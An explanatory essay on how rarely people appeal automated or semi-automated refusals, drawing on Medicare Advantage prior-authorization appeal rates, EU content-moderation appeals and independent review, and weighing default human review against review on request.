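Many automated or semi-automated decisions get human review only if the person affected requests it. The default is no review, so people who need one don't get it if they do nothing.

American health insurance shows how few people ask for a refusal to be reviewed. Insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to the government's health plan for older people. In 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of its refusals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

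Out of every 100 refusals, about 9 changed and 88 or 89 stood because nobody appealed. If the unappealed refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, another 71 would have changed. The true number is probably much lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because the original request may have lacked the required documents (KFF, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, 2026). KFF's figures don't distinguish refusals by software from refusals by staff, so they are evidence about review on request, not about AI errors.

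The pattern on social media is similar. Since the EU gave users the right to challenge moderation decisions, they have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, independent settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These were disputes that someone had taken beyond the platform, so the 52% doesn't show how often moderation decisions are wrong in general.

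Making review the default would reach the people who never appeal, but it might correct fewer errors. Suppose 30 of every 100 refusals are wrong. Appeals at the Medicare Advantage rate might correct 9 of them. A clerk who reviews all 100 refusals and catches errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands would correct about 4. Patients choose which cases to appeal, know facts that the clerk doesn't and care about the result. The benefit of default review depends on giving the reviewer some of the same advantages.

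One option is to make the reviewer answerable to someone else. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which mainly covers people on low incomes, and federal insurance marketplace plans have no such automatic step. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid and 43% on the marketplace. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review leads insurers to examine appeals more closely. The three markets also differ in their patients and other rules, so the automatic step may explain only part of the gap.
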